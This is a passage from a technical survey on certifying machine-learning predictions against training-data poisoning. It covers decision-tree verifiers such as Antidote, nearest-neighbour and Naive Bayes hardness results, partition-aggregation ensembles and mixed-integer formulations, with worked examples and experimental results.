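Every training point lies on one side of every candidate split, so deleting it can change all the scores at once. Machine unlearning programs, which delete training points on request, have to deal with this. The method in *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) stores the label counts for many candidate splits, updates them after each deletion, and retrains part of the tree if a different split now scores best. *DynFrs* (2024) uses trees that consider only about 5 to 20 random thresholds per feature, which makes the best split less likely to change. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2023) describes another system, HedgeCut, which marks the splits that a small number of deletions cannot change. These systems handle the deletions that someone requests, whereas a verifier has to consider every set of deletions within the budget.

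The table shows what happens to the prediction for the input 5 when an attacker deletes the white points at 7, 8, 9 and 10.

| Points deleted | Score of "≤ 10" | Score of "≤ 3" | Group that input 5 joins | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | 5.94 | 7 white, 2 black | White |
| 7 | 3.00 | 5.25 | 6 white, 2 black | White |
| 7, 8 | 2.86 | 4.36 | 5 white, 2 black | White |
| 7, 8, 9 | 2.67 | 3.17 | 4 white, 2 black | White |
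| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2.40 | 1.50 | 5 black | Black |

The fourth deletion makes "≤ 3" the best split, which moves the input 5 into a group of five black points. No three deletions change the prediction, so the breaking number is 4. A verifier that kept the split fixed at "≤ 10" would wrongly certify a budget of 4, because four deletions leave at least three white points against two black ones in the original group.

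With only one numeric feature and fixed thresholds, a verifier can still find the exact answer in polynomial time, because the splits are nested, meaning that every point left of one threshold is also left of the next. Suppose the attacker wants a particular split to win. The verifier first fixes how many points of each label the attacker deletes on each side of that split, which determines its score. It then sweeps through the points from left to right, tracking only how many points of each label it has deleted so far. These counts and the totals determine the score of every other split, so the verifier can check that none beats the intended winner. It repeats this for each possible winner and each choice of totals. With several features, the splits cross each other, so a single sweep can't track them all.

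### Running the learner on many training sets at once

Antidote, Drews and colleagues' verifier, works with any number of features but is not complete. It uses abstract interpretation, a program verification technique that runs a program on a description of many possible inputs instead of on one input. Antidote's description is a pair (T, n), which stands for every subset of T missing at most n points. At the start, T is the whole training set and n is the budget, so the pair represents the perturbation set exactly. In the example with a budget of 2, one pair represents 92 training sets.

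Antidote then carries out each step of the learner on pairs. To follow x to one side of a split, it keeps the points of T on that side and caps n at the number of points kept. This step is sound because any point missing from that side was also missing from the training set.

The next step is to bound each label's share of the group. With n = 2, the group of seven white and two black points keeps between 5 and 7 white points and between 7 and 9 points in total, so plain interval division puts the white share between 5/9 and 1. No actual subset has a share of 5/9, because that fraction combines the white count after two deletions with the group size before them. Sorting gives the best possible lower bound, 5/7. Both intervals are sound, since each contains every share that can occur. Antidote uses the tighter one for shares, but it calculates impurities and scores with plain interval arithmetic.

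Each candidate split now has a range of scores instead of a single score. Antidote finds the smallest upper bound among the splits that divide every training set in the collection into two non-empty parts, and keeps each split whose lower bound is no higher than that. This never discards a split that is best on one of the training sets. Let s be the split with that smallest upper bound. On any training set in the collection, the best split scores no higher than s, and s scores no higher than its upper bound. The best split's lower bound is at most its score, so it can't exceed the upper bound of s.

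If several splits remain, x may end up in several different groups. Antidote can merge the pairs (T₁, n₁) and (T₂, n₂) into one pair that contains all the points of both, with

n = max(|T₁ \ T₂| + n₂, |T₂ \ T₁| + n₁),

where T₁ \ T₂ contains the points of T₁ that are not in T₂. This is enough deletions to recover any subset that either pair stood for. At the end, the prediction is robust if the lowest possible share of one label exceeds the highest possible share of every other. No step loses a real outcome, so the whole procedure is sound.

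### Where the bounds become too loose

As Drews and colleagues point out, "≤ 10" remains a best split in the example whichever two points the attacker deletes, so the prediction for 5 is robust to a budget of 2. But the published rules can't prove this. The table compares the ranges from those rules with two tighter calculations.

| Split | Score on all 13 points | Interval arithmetic | Best range if each side can lose two points | Best range if the sides share two deletions |
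|---|---|---|---|---|
| "≤ 3" | 5.94 | 1.71 to 11.35 | 2.86 to 5.94 | 3.75 to 5.94 |
| "≤ 10" | 3.11 | 0 to 5.14 | 0 to 3.11 | 0 to 3.11 |
| "≤ 11" | 4.20 | 1.25 to 6.56 | 1.75 to 4.20 | 1.75 to 4.20 |

With interval arithmetic, the smallest upper bound is 5.14. The lower bound for "≤ 3" is only 1.71, so Antidote has to keep that split, which puts the input 5 in a group of four white and five black points. The proof fails there, and fails in the same way even for a budget of 1.

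Computing exact ranges for each side still doesn't rule out "≤ 3", because its lower bound of 2.86 is below 3.11. That calculation lets the attacker delete two points on each side. Limiting the attacker to two deletions in total raises the lower bound to 3.75, which rules out the split. The five remaining splits, "≤ 8" to "≤ 12", all put 5 in a group where white keeps its majority, so this calculation proves the prediction robust.

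Merging can lose much more. Drews and colleagues illustrate this with the nine points at or below 10, a budget of one deletion and the input 4, where the splits "≤ 3" and "≤ 4" both remain possible. Under "≤ 4", the input joins the points 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Under "≤ 3", it joins 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The merged pair contains all nine points again, and the deletion budget n rises from 1 to 4 + 1 = 5. The two separate pairs represented 12 possible groups, but the merged pair represents 382, most of which mix points from the two sides in ways no split could produce.

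A pair also records only how many points are missing, not which ones. In the attack on the input 5, "≤ 3" is chosen only because the points 7 to 10 are missing. But after Antidote follows that split, its pair for the right-hand side still includes groups that contain all four points. Later steps must therefore allow for deletions under which that split would not have been chosen.

### Keeping the cases apart

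Antidote can avoid merging by keeping a list of pairs, one for each split that remains possible. Each of the five splits from the tighter calculation gives a white majority when kept separate. The closest case is "≤ 12", which has at least five white points against four black ones. Merging the five splits produces a group of seven white and four black points with up to six deletions, which could leave one white point against four black ones.

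However, the list can grow exponentially with depth. If ten splits remain possible at every step, there are 10,000 pairs at depth 4. Larger budgets widen the ranges, so more splits overlap and the list grows faster.

Drews and colleagues tested both versions on images of handwritten ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images and trees of depth 1 to 4. They tried to certify 100 random test images, allowing one hour per attempt. In one variant of the data, each of the 784 pixels is either black or white. The results below are for this variant, with a budget of 64 removals and a tree of depth 3, which classifies 97.8% of the test images correctly.

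| Version | Images certified | Average time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cases | 52 | 32 s | 1,650 MB |
| Merged | 15 | 0.7 s | 150 MB |

Neither version ran out of time in this experiment, so the proofs for the other 48 images failed because the bounds were inconclusive. Antidote doesn't search for attacks, so it can't show which of those predictions are fragile.

At the same budget, keeping cases separate took an average of 0.3 seconds at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 32 at depth 3 and 933 at depth 4. With a budget of 128 at depth 4, every attempt with separate cases timed out, while the merged version certified one image. The best result Drews and colleagues highlight is a proof for a single image that covers 192 removals (about 1.5% of the training set) and took 90 seconds.

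Greyscale pixels make the task much harder because the thresholds depend on the data. The learner places each threshold halfway between two neighbouring values, so deleting a point can create a new threshold. With the values 3, 4 and 7, for example, the thresholds are 3.5 and 5.5, but deleting the 4 replaces both with 5. Antidote represents all the thresholds between two neighbouring values by a single range. If x falls inside the range, Antidote has to follow both branches. At depth 2, it certified 38 of the 100 greyscale images for a budget of 64, in about 800 seconds each. At depth 3, with separate cases, every attempt timed out, even for a budget of 0.05%, or about six images.

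On the Iris flower data, the tool could prove very little at depth 1 because one of the tree's leaves contained equal numbers of two species. Removing a single training example could therefore change the prediction for any flower that reached that leaf. A second split separated the two species and made the predictions more stable.

*Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning* (Vos et al., 2023) concludes from Antidote's results that four poisoned points are often enough to leave a tree of depth 4 with no guarantee. That is too pessimistic for the black-and-white digits, given the proof for 128 removals, but such proofs are rare at depth 4. The paper proposes adding random noise to training instead. This bounds the tree's expected accuracy under poisoning, whereas Antidote's proofs concern individual predictions.

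### Changed labels and missing points

The pair (T, n) can describe other kinds of tampering if the formula for the label shares changes to match. *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021) extended Antidote to wrong labels and to points missing from the training set. For the group with seven white and two black points, two label changes put the white share between 5/9 and 1, while adding two missing points puts it between 7/11 and 9/11.

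Missing points can have any features, so there may be infinitely many possible training sets. A proof is still possible because a new point affects a split only through its label and the side it falls on. On the black-and-white digits at depth 2, the tool certified 68% of predictions against inserting up to 1% new points, even though there are more than 10^30,460 possible training sets.

The tool can also combine several kinds of change, or restrict them to one part of the data. This helps when a user suspects a particular bias, such as an employer wrongly giving some women poor evaluations.

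The next table shows the percentage of test predictions that the tool certified on three other data sets, using separate cases throughout. COMPAS is used to predict reoffending from criminal records, Drug Consumption to predict drug use from personality, and Adult Income to predict earnings. The trees have depth 1 for the first two and depth 2 for the third. A dash means that the tool needed more than 96 GB of memory.

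| Data set | Training points | Change | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | Labels | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | Insertions | 94.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | Labels | 71.5 | 47.8 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | Insertions | 81.9 | 52.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | Labels | 72.9 | 70.2 | 34.8 | – |
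| Adult Income | 32,561 | Insertions | 86.9 | 72.8 | 60.9 | – |

As with the majority-vote learner, label changes do more damage than insertions. The differences between data sets depend partly on how well a single split can separate the labels. An even mix of two labels has an impurity of 0.5. After the best first split, the average impurity is 0.45 on COMPAS, 0.35 on Drug Consumption and 0.30 on Adult Income.

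Deeper trees are harder to certify. When 0.2% of the labels in Drug Consumption may be wrong, the certified share falls from 94.5% at depth 1 to 55.9% at depth 2 and 4.5% at depth 3. Each split leaves fewer points in x's group, but the attacker can still use the whole budget there. If a split halves the data, a budget of 0.1% of the training set becomes 0.2% of the group.

The time and memory needed also rise steeply as more wrong labels are allowed. For one Adult Income prediction, allowing 0.1% wrong labels takes 0.6 seconds and 0.01 GB of memory, while allowing 0.6% takes 5,200 seconds and 60 GB.

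To find out how many of the uncertified predictions were fragile, Meyer and colleagues took 100 test inputs from COMPAS and retrained on 10,000 randomly altered training sets. With 0.5% of labels changed, they found attacks on four inputs. The tool had certified only 9.3% of predictions at that budget, so about 87% remained undecided. With 3% of labels changed, they found attacks on 32 inputs. Random changes easily miss attacks, so these counts don't show how loose the bounds are.

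The certified share can also differ between groups of people. With 0.4% of the COMPAS labels in doubt, the tool certified 50.4% of predictions for white women but none for Black people. The best split separates the labels less well for Black people, and random testing found more attacks on their predictions, which suggests that the gap comes at least partly from the data. The certified share also depends on which labels are assumed to be in doubt. At a budget of 0.2%, the overall share rises from 47.8% to 71.5% if only the positive labels of Black people are in doubt.

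A directed search should find more attacks than random testing. Calzavara and colleagues' attack flips one label at a time, each time choosing the flip that most reduces the tree's accuracy. For each split, it marks the points whose labels could change without changing which split is chosen. To test a flip, it retrains only the part of the tree below the first split that the flip might affect. On a set of emails labelled as spam or not, attacking a small forest of trees by flipping 10% of the labels took about three hours, while the same search with full retraining took seven. A version that accepts the first harmful flip it finds took 15 minutes. The attack is designed to lower accuracy on a whole test set, so it gives no upper bound on the breaking number of a particular prediction, but the same shortcut would speed up a search for such a bound.

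### Whether exact verification is hard

No published theorem seems to settle whether exact verification of greedy trees under removal is NP-hard. Deciding whether a prediction is fragile is in NP because greedy training is fast, and it takes polynomial time when the number of yes/no questions is fixed. The open case is when the number of questions grows with the data.

A well-known hardness result about decision trees concerns finding a small tree that fits given examples. *Properly Learning Decision Trees with Queries Is NP-Hard* (2023) traces this result back to work by Pitt and Valiant in 1988. The result doesn't imply anything about how hard a greedy learner's predictions are to verify, because a greedy learner doesn't look for the smallest tree.

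There is some reason to expect exact verification to be hard for decision trees. To make a new split win, an attacker may have to worsen the scores of many competing splits, each of which responds to different deletions. The attacker would then need to choose a few points to delete so that every competing split loses at least one point it depends on, which resembles the NP-complete hitting set problem. But every deletion also changes the score of the split the attacker wants to win, and a hardness proof would have to account for that.

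Recent exact methods for trees and ensembles mostly solve other problems. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) computes the smallest number of features of a test input that must change to alter a forest's decision, but it treats the forest as fixed and does not consider training. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* combines the breaking numbers of separately trained models. It requires the exact numbers, whereas Antidote and its extension give only lower bounds for a tree.

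## One budget against many predictions or many voters

The verifiers described so far let the attacker use the whole budget against one prediction. An attacker who wants to lower a model's accuracy has to choose a single altered training set for all of the model's predictions. Computing the largest number of predictions that k changes can alter at once may be hard, even when each prediction is easy to check by itself. A defender can also benefit from a shared budget. If many models vote on a prediction and each training point is used to train only one of them, the attacker has to divide the budget among the models, and counting votes gives a certificate of robustness.

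### Choosing deletions against many test inputs

For the nearest-neighbour rule with K = 1, counting the labels near x is enough to verify any one prediction, but finding the deletions that change the most predictions is NP-hard. The proof uses the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph contains a k-clique, which is a set of k vertices that are all joined to each other.

Take a graph with n vertices. For each vertex i, put a training point with label A at the unit vector e_i, which has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. Add one training point with label B whose coordinates all equal −1/(2n). For each edge, put a test input halfway between the training points of its two ends. The squared distances from the test input for the edge between i and j to the training points are as follows.

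| Training point | Label | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| e_i and e_j | A | 1/2 |
| The B point | B | 1/2 + 5/(4n) |
| Any other vertex | A | 3/2 |

The two ends are equally close, but both have label A, so the rule predicts A however it breaks the tie. If the attacker deletes one end, the other still decides the prediction. If the attacker deletes both, the B point is the nearest one left and the prediction changes. The B point sits slightly to the other side of the origin because at the origin it would be as close as the two ends. Deleting the B point never helps the attacker.

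The number of changed predictions is therefore the number of edges with both ends among the deleted vertices. A set of k vertices has at most k(k − 1)/2 edges between them, and has that many only if the vertices form a clique. So k deletions can change k(k − 1)/2 predictions exactly when the graph has a k-clique. A fast method for the shared question would find cliques quickly, even though it is easy to see that every prediction in the construction has a breaking number of 2.

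With K = 3, it is hard even to decide whether k deletions can change all the predictions. The construction adds a second B point slightly farther out than the first, but still closer to every test input than the unrelated vertices. Each test input now has two A neighbours and one B neighbour. Deleting either A neighbour makes the second B point a neighbour, which changes the prediction to B. To change every prediction, the attacker must delete at least one end of every edge, so the smallest successful attack is a minimum vertex cover.

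### Adding up separate certificates

A verifier can prove that a whole group of predictions is robust by checking each one separately, since any altered training set that changes several predictions must change at least one. The problem becomes harder when some predictions are fragile and we want to know how many of them a single altered training set can change at once.

The usual approach is to certify each test input separately and report the share that pass. This gives a sound guarantee for the whole test set, because no permitted tampering changes the certified predictions. But it counts every other prediction as lost, which may be far too pessimistic. For example, suppose the training points are the 10 vertices of a graph and the test inputs are its 15 edges. No three vertices are all joined to each other, and a prediction changes exactly when both endpoints of its edge are deleted.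 With a budget of three deletions, separate certificates cover none of the 15 test inputs, since two deletions can change any single prediction. Yet three deletions can change at most two predictions in total, so at least 13 of the 15 stay the same under any attack.

The separate figure is still the right one for someone concerned with one particular prediction, such as a loan applicant whose application an attacker might target. It is too low only as an estimate of worst-case accuracy.

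For the rule in which every training point within a fixed radius votes, Jia and colleagues recover some of the loss with little computation by grouping test inputs whose predicted labels all differ. A training point has only one label, so deleting it can take a supporting vote from at most one member of the group. The next example has four test inputs and a budget of 10 replacements, where each replacement is one deletion and one insertion. Ties go to the rival label.

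| Predicted label | Lead in votes | Lead after 10 insertions for the rival | Certified separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 4 | No |
| 1 | 15 | 5 | No |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | No |
| 3 | 25 | 15 | Yes |

The method assumes, in the attacker's favor, that each inserted point helps the rival at all four test inputs. The attacker must erase the remaining leads with deletions, and has only 10. Overturning the first two predictions takes 4 + 5 = 9 deletions, and overturning the third as well would take 15 in total. At least two of the four predictions therefore remain unchanged, whereas certifying each prediction separately guarantees only one.

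The gain depends on how the inputs are grouped. Jia and colleagues first set aside the inputs they can certify alone and those that no grouping could certify. They then build each group from the rest by taking the input with the largest lead for each label. On MNIST, this raised the certified accuracy by 15.1% at 1,000 poisoned images. The argument fails for the K-neighbour rule because inserting a point can also remove a supporting vote by pushing out an old neighbour.

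### Missing values in a Naive Bayes classifier

The same contrast between one test input and several appears with a different learner and a different kind of tampering. A Naive Bayes classifier gives each label a score. It starts with the label's share of the training points and multiplies it, for each feature, by the share of that label's points that agree with x on that feature. If N of the n training points have the label and E_j of them agree with x on feature j, the score is

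(N/n) × (E_1/N) × (E_2/N) × … × (E_d/N).

In *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, Bian, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) test whether a naive Bayes prediction stays the same however the missing feature values in the training data are filled in. Karlaš and colleagues asked the same question about nearest neighbours. A label's score is lowest if all the missing values in its training points disagree with the test input x, and highest if they all agree. Different labels have different training points, so the predicted label can have its lowest score while a rival has its highest. The prediction is therefore robust exactly when the predicted label's lowest score is above every rival's highest. Computing these scores takes about as long as training the classifier, and the verifier can reuse the counts from the training data for any number of test inputs.

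When the attacker chooses which values to erase, the smallest number of erasures that makes the prediction for a single test input x uncertain is still easy to compute. Bian and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that erases values either only from points with the predicted label or only from points with the rival label. It needs a small correction, because the rival label's points may run out of values worth erasing. Suppose ten points are white and half of them agree with x on each of two features, which gives white a score of 10 × ½ × ½ = 2.5 (leaving out the common factor 1/n). Two points are black. One agrees with x on the first feature and both agree on the second, so black scores 1. Erasing one value from each colour can lower white's score to 2 and raise black's to 2, which is enough to make the prediction uncertain. Erasing only white values takes three erasures, and erasing only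 black values never works. Trying every way of dividing the erasures between the two labels fixes the algorithm and still takes polynomial time.

With several test inputs and three or more features, finding the fewest erasures that make all the predictions uncertain is NP-complete. The proof turns each edge of a graph into a test input, with the edge's two ends as values of two different features. Each vertex's value occurs only once among the training points with the predicted label. Erasing it means its count could be zero, which would make the whole product zero for every edge at that vertex. The smallest attack is again a minimum vertex cover. One erasure can affect many test inputs, so the best erasure for one input may be a poor choice overall.

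### Voting on separate parts of the data

Least squares and decision trees are hard to verify because one changed point can affect everything the learner does. A defender who is free to pick the learner can use one designed to prevent this. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation (2021) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and predicts the label that gets the most votes.

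Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 31 votes for cat, 14 for dog and 5 for other labels. Each changed vote reduces cat's lead over dog by at most two. Eight changed votes can narrow the count to 23 to 22, and a ninth can put dog ahead. The prediction therefore withstands any tampering that reaches at most 8 of the parts. The general formula is the same as the vote-lead certificate for nearest neighbours, with models in place of neighbours.

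To convert a bound on changed votes into a bound on changed training points, the defender must assign each point to a part using only the point itself, for example by hashing its contents. If the program assigned points by their position in a list, one insertion could shift all the later points into different parts. With a hash, an insertion or a deletion affects one part, but a replacement can affect two, as Jia and colleagues note, because the new point may belong to a different part from the old one. The certificate in the example therefore covers 8 insertions and deletions but only 4 replacements. For relabelling, the defender can assign points by their features alone, so that a relabelled point stays in its part.

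The models must be deterministic but can otherwise be of any kind, including deep neural networks. The defender trains them once and then certifies each prediction by counting votes. The defender assumes the worst case, in which any change to a part can give its model any vote, so there is no need to analyze how a model responds to a changed training point. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the unit-cost assumption in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*. The certificate is exact if the assumption holds and is otherwise a lower bound on the ensemble's robustness.

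Hammoudeh and Lowd also extend the method to numerical predictions, such as house prices, by using the median of the models' outputs instead of the most common label. With an odd number of models, the median is below a threshold as long as more than half of the outputs are, so each output counts as a vote for "below" or "above", and the same certificate applies.

### The price of splitting

The certificate applies only to the ensemble. A single model trained on all the data may make the same prediction and still be fragile, so the defender has to use the ensemble in place of that model to benefit from the certificate.

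The ensemble is often less accurate than a single model, because each of its models is trained on only a fraction of the data. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments on tables of house sales, weather records and similar data, replacing one model with an ensemble trained on the largest number of parts lowered the highest certified accuracy by up to 28%. They point out that earlier tests on images understate this loss, because those tests made up for the small parts with altered copies of the training images or with features from a pretrained model, which are harder to get for ordinary tables.

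Splitting the training data can also reduce the robustness that a learner already has. Suppose a nearest-neighbour rule that uses the whole data set withstands R changes. If the defender divides the data into T parts and reduces the number of neighbours in proportion, each part's rule withstands about R/T changes. An attacker needs to overturn only about half the parts, so the ensemble withstands about R/2 changes, half as many as the single rule.

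In the experiments, ensembles of other models certified more predictions at small budgets than a single nearest-neighbour rule did, with a peak certified accuracy up to 3.5 times as high. The predictions that the nearest-neighbour rule did certify usually withstood far larger budgets. On the weather data, the rule's largest certified budget was five times that of the best ensemble.

### Using each model's own breaking number

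If the defender can verify the individual models, they don't have to assume that a single change can flip any model's vote. Suppose four of five models vote white, with breaking numbers 3, 4, 5 and 6. An attacker must flip two of those votes for black to win, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes. The ensemble therefore withstands 6 changes, while the vote count alone certifies only 1. With two labels, the calculation only requires sorting the breaking numbers and adding up the smallest ones. Because the parts of the training set don't overlap, a change to one model's part never affects another model's breaking number.

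With more than two labels, the attacker has more ways to close the gap between the winner and a rival. Moving a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two. Moving a vote from the winner to a third label, or from a third label to the rival, closes it by only one but may require fewer changes to the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* treats this as a knapsack problem. For each rival, its algorithm goes through the models one by one and records the fewest changes needed to close the gap by each possible amount. The time needed for each rival grows with the square of the number of models. The algorithm doesn't need to check whether the rival also beats every other label, because the prediction changes as soon as any label overtakes the winner.

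The result is exact for label changes if the individual breaking numbers are exact, as they are for the very wide networks the paper studies. The result also weakens the case for using many small parts. On CIFAR-10, the median number of label changes withstood per test image was up to 26.5% higher with 10 parts and known breaking numbers than with 1,000 parts and vote counting. Using fewer parts also means training far fewer models.

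For most learners, nobody has a fast way to compute these numbers, so Hammoudeh and Lowd fall back on retraining each model with each of its training points left out in turn. If the model's vote never changes, the attacker needs at least two deletions to change it. This takes about one extra training run per training point. Proving that each vote withstands two deletions would take a run for every pair of points in a part. The guarantee covers only deletions.

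### When the parts overlap

A defender can train more models without giving each one less data if their training sets overlap. Wang, Levine and Feizi's Finite Aggregation divides the training set into small blocks and gives each block to several models. One changed point can then corrupt several votes, and the number of corrupted votes depends on which points the attacker picks.

For example, suppose each corner of the triangle from the earlier sections is a training point, and each side is a model trained on the two points at its ends. These models vote white if they have both their points and black otherwise. Two more models always vote white. The vote starts at five to zero for white, so black needs three votes to win. If the models shared no training points, this would take three deletions. Here two are enough, because any two corners touch all three sides.

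The same construction works for any graph with m edges, using m edge models and m − 1 models that always vote white. Black wins only if the attacker corrupts every edge model, so the breaking number is the size of the smallest vertex cover. Exact verification of a vote among models with overlapping data is therefore NP-hard, even though each model is trivial to verify and the votes are easy to count.

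Hammoudeh and Lowd prove hardness using a more general problem, partial set cover. Given a collection of sets, the task is to find the fewest that together contain at least a given number of elements. Each element becomes a model, and each set becomes a block of training data used to train the models for its elements. Extra models that use none of these blocks fix the number of votes the attacker has to change. Finding the fewest blocks that reach enough models is then the same as solving the covering problem. Their theorem still relies on the unit-cost assumption, so it concerns the best certificate available to someone who knows only the votes and which model uses which block. In the graph example, the assumption holds for the models themselves, so the hardness applies to the ensemble's actual breaking number.

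A greedy search approximates the answer by repeatedly picking the block that goes to the most models not yet corrupted. If no block goes to more than s models, the greedy count is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/s times the minimum, so dividing the count by this factor gives a valid lower bound. For s = 17, the largest value in the experiments, the factor is about 3.4. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that dividing by such a factor usually cancels everything gained from the overlap. They instead use an integer-programming solver, which often finds the answer within seconds and gives a valid bound if stopped early.

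Their program for the unit-cost case needs a correction, because it requires the attacker to corrupt one model too few and certifies the resulting number of changes as safe. Suppose four of five models vote white, and two of those four train on the same block. The program finds that one change can corrupt one model, so it certifies a budget of 1. But a change to the shared block can corrupt both models, which leaves white with two votes out of five. The certified budget should be 0, one less than the fewest changes that can corrupt the two models the attacker needs. The two calculations agree when the models train on separate parts of the data. The version of the program that uses the models' own breaking numbers already counts correctly.

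That version gave the largest certified budgets of all the ensembles tested. On about 2,600 house sales in Ames, Iowa, it guaranteed that half of the price estimates would stay within 15% of the true price even if up to 1% of the training data were deleted.

Wang and colleagues' own certificate avoids the covering problem. It works out how much each block could reduce the winner's lead and adds up the largest of these effects, which takes polynomial time. Ooi explains in *Improved Ensemble-Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning* that this sum can count the same model twice when two changed blocks are both in its training data. The certificate is therefore sound but may understate the ensemble's robustness.

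### Many predictions by the same voters

An attacker who corrupts a model affects its votes on every test input, so separate certificates are loose for ensembles too. Suppose three models classify three images. Models 1 and 2 are right about the first image, models 2 and 3 about the second, and models 1 and 3 about the third. The majority vote is right on all three. An attacker who can corrupt one model can change the vote on any given image, so separate certificates guarantee an accuracy of 0%. But one image keeps both its correct votes whichever model is corrupted, so the worst-case accuracy is 33%.

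Ooi uses a mixed-integer program to find the worst case for a whole batch of test inputs. Its variables are the numbers of changes the attacker makes to each part of the training set, and the program maximises the number of wrong predictions. It can account for overlapping parts, the models' own robustness, and a run-off in which every model votes for one of the two leading labels. An earlier program by Chen and colleagues handled only plain voting on non-overlapping parts.

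The table gives the percentage of test images that each method certifies as correct. GTSRB contains photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The "best" columns allow overlapping parts, run-offs and several models per part.

| Data set | Parts | Budget | Plain voting, separate | Best, separate | Plain voting, joint | Best, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 10 | 46.30 | 52.95 | 54.34 | 58.41 |
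| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 51.16 | 53.24 | 53.98 | 57.94 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 300 | 77.24 | 81.32 | 80.87 | 83.83 |

The two plain-voting columns use the same learner, so the difference between them comes entirely from the certificate. This difference is 8.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 2.8 on GTSRB and 3.6 on MNIST. The defender gets this improvement without retraining or losing accuracy. The "best" columns also change the learner, which accounts for some of their gain.

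The solver can't handle all 10,000 test images in one program. For CIFAR-10 with budgets up to 10, Ooi used batches of 400 images. Each batch took about nine minutes on average for plain voting. Adding up the results for 25 batches lets the attacker choose a new set of parts for every batch, which no real attacker could do. Like separate certificates, the totals are therefore still lower bounds on the worst-case accuracy, and larger batches could raise them further.

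## Using a mixed-integer solver when no shortcut exists

Hammoudeh and Lowd, and later Ooi, used a mixed-integer solver when counting votes no longer gave the best certificate for an ensemble. The same kind of solver can also verify a single learner that has no shortcut. The user describes the attacker's problem as variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise, and the solver uses a general method to search for the best solution. The search can take exponential time, but it gives valid bounds on the answer whenever it stops.

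### Branch and bound

In a mixed-integer program, some variables can take any value in a range and others must be whole numbers. A poisoning problem typically has a variable for each training point that equals 1 if the attacker changes the point and 0 otherwise. These 0/1 variables make the problem hard. If they could take fractional values such as 0.3, the problem would often be a linear program, which computers solve quickly. This easier version, called a relaxation, allows every real attack and many impossible ones, so its minimum is never higher than the true minimum.

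The solver first solves the relaxation. If every switch comes out as 0 or 1, the solution is a real attack and the search is over. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional switch and creates two branches, fixing the switch at 0 in one and at 1 in the other. It then solves the relaxation of each branch and repeats the process. It drops a branch if the relaxation has no solution or the branch's bound shows that it can't beat the best attack found so far.

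Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is an attack, and the smallest lower bound among the open branches is a certificate of the minimum number of changes an attack needs. The number of changes is a whole number, so if the smallest bound is 10.2, every attack needs at least 11 changes.

### The label-flip program

Gupta and colleagues write their robustness measure r as a program of this kind. (r is the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits all the labels and gives the test input x its target label.) The variables are the weights w, the bias b and a switch δ_i for each training point. The solver minimises the sum of the δ_i subject to

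y_t(w·x + b) ≥ ε,

y_i(w·x_i + b) + Mδ_i ≥ ε for every i,

y_i(w·x_i + b) − M(1 − δ_i) ≤ −ε for every i.

y_t is the target label, ε is a tiny positive number and M is a large constant. If δ_i is 0, the second line makes the classifier fit label i. If δ_i is 1, the third line makes the classifier get that label wrong. In each case, M is large enough that the other line has no effect. This is called a big-M encoding.

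The choice of M matters a great deal. Suppose 30 training points have a single feature. Ten lie at 1 with the label −1, and ten each lie at 2 and 3 with the label +1. The test input is at 4 and its target label is −1. The best classifier that gives the test input this label puts its boundary between 3 and 4 and misclassifies only the ten points at 1, so r = 10. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes no labels, so only the ratio of M to ε matters, and we can set ε to 1.

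| M | Lower bound from the first relaxation | Minimum of the full program |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 10 |

Setting M = 4 gives the wrong answer. The best classifier's score must fall from at least 1 at position 3 to at most −1 at position 4, so its score at position 1 is at least 5. But the program limits the score of a flipped point there to at most 3, which rules this classifier out. The next-best option labels everything −1 and takes 20 flips, so the verifier would certify a budget of 19 even though ten flips are enough.

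A large M is safe but weakens the relaxation. With M = 1,000, the solver can label everything −1 and set the switch for each misclassified point to just 0.002. Gupta and colleagues set M to 1,000 and ε to 10^−10, a ratio of 10^13. On their census data, with 80,136 training points, the value of the first relaxation is then below 2 × 10^−8 for every test input. *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties* (2025) describes the same weakness in a similar program for support vector machines, whose relaxation is almost trivial whatever the data. The paper shows that relaxing the switches replaces the number of errors with the hinge loss divided by M. The hinge loss grows with a point's distance from the correct side of the boundary, so the relaxed program no longer counts errors.

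Such a large ratio can also cause numerical errors. Solvers usually treat a value within about 10^−6 of a whole number as whole, so they may accept a switch of 2 × 10^−13 as 0 and report that no flips are needed. This error can make a lower bound too low but not too high.

The remedy is to find the smallest safe M for the data at hand. *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines* (Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2024) does this for a classifier that caps the penalty for any one training point. Two of its methods solve a series of problems without switches to find better values of M, and another moves some constraints into the quantity being minimised.

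### Why the search grows with the budget

When M is large, fractional switches add almost nothing to the bound on the number of flips, while each switch fixed at 1 adds one. To prove that no attack with k flips exists, the solver has to keep splitting each branch until it has fixed k + 1 switches at 1 or the labels it has fixed contradict each other.

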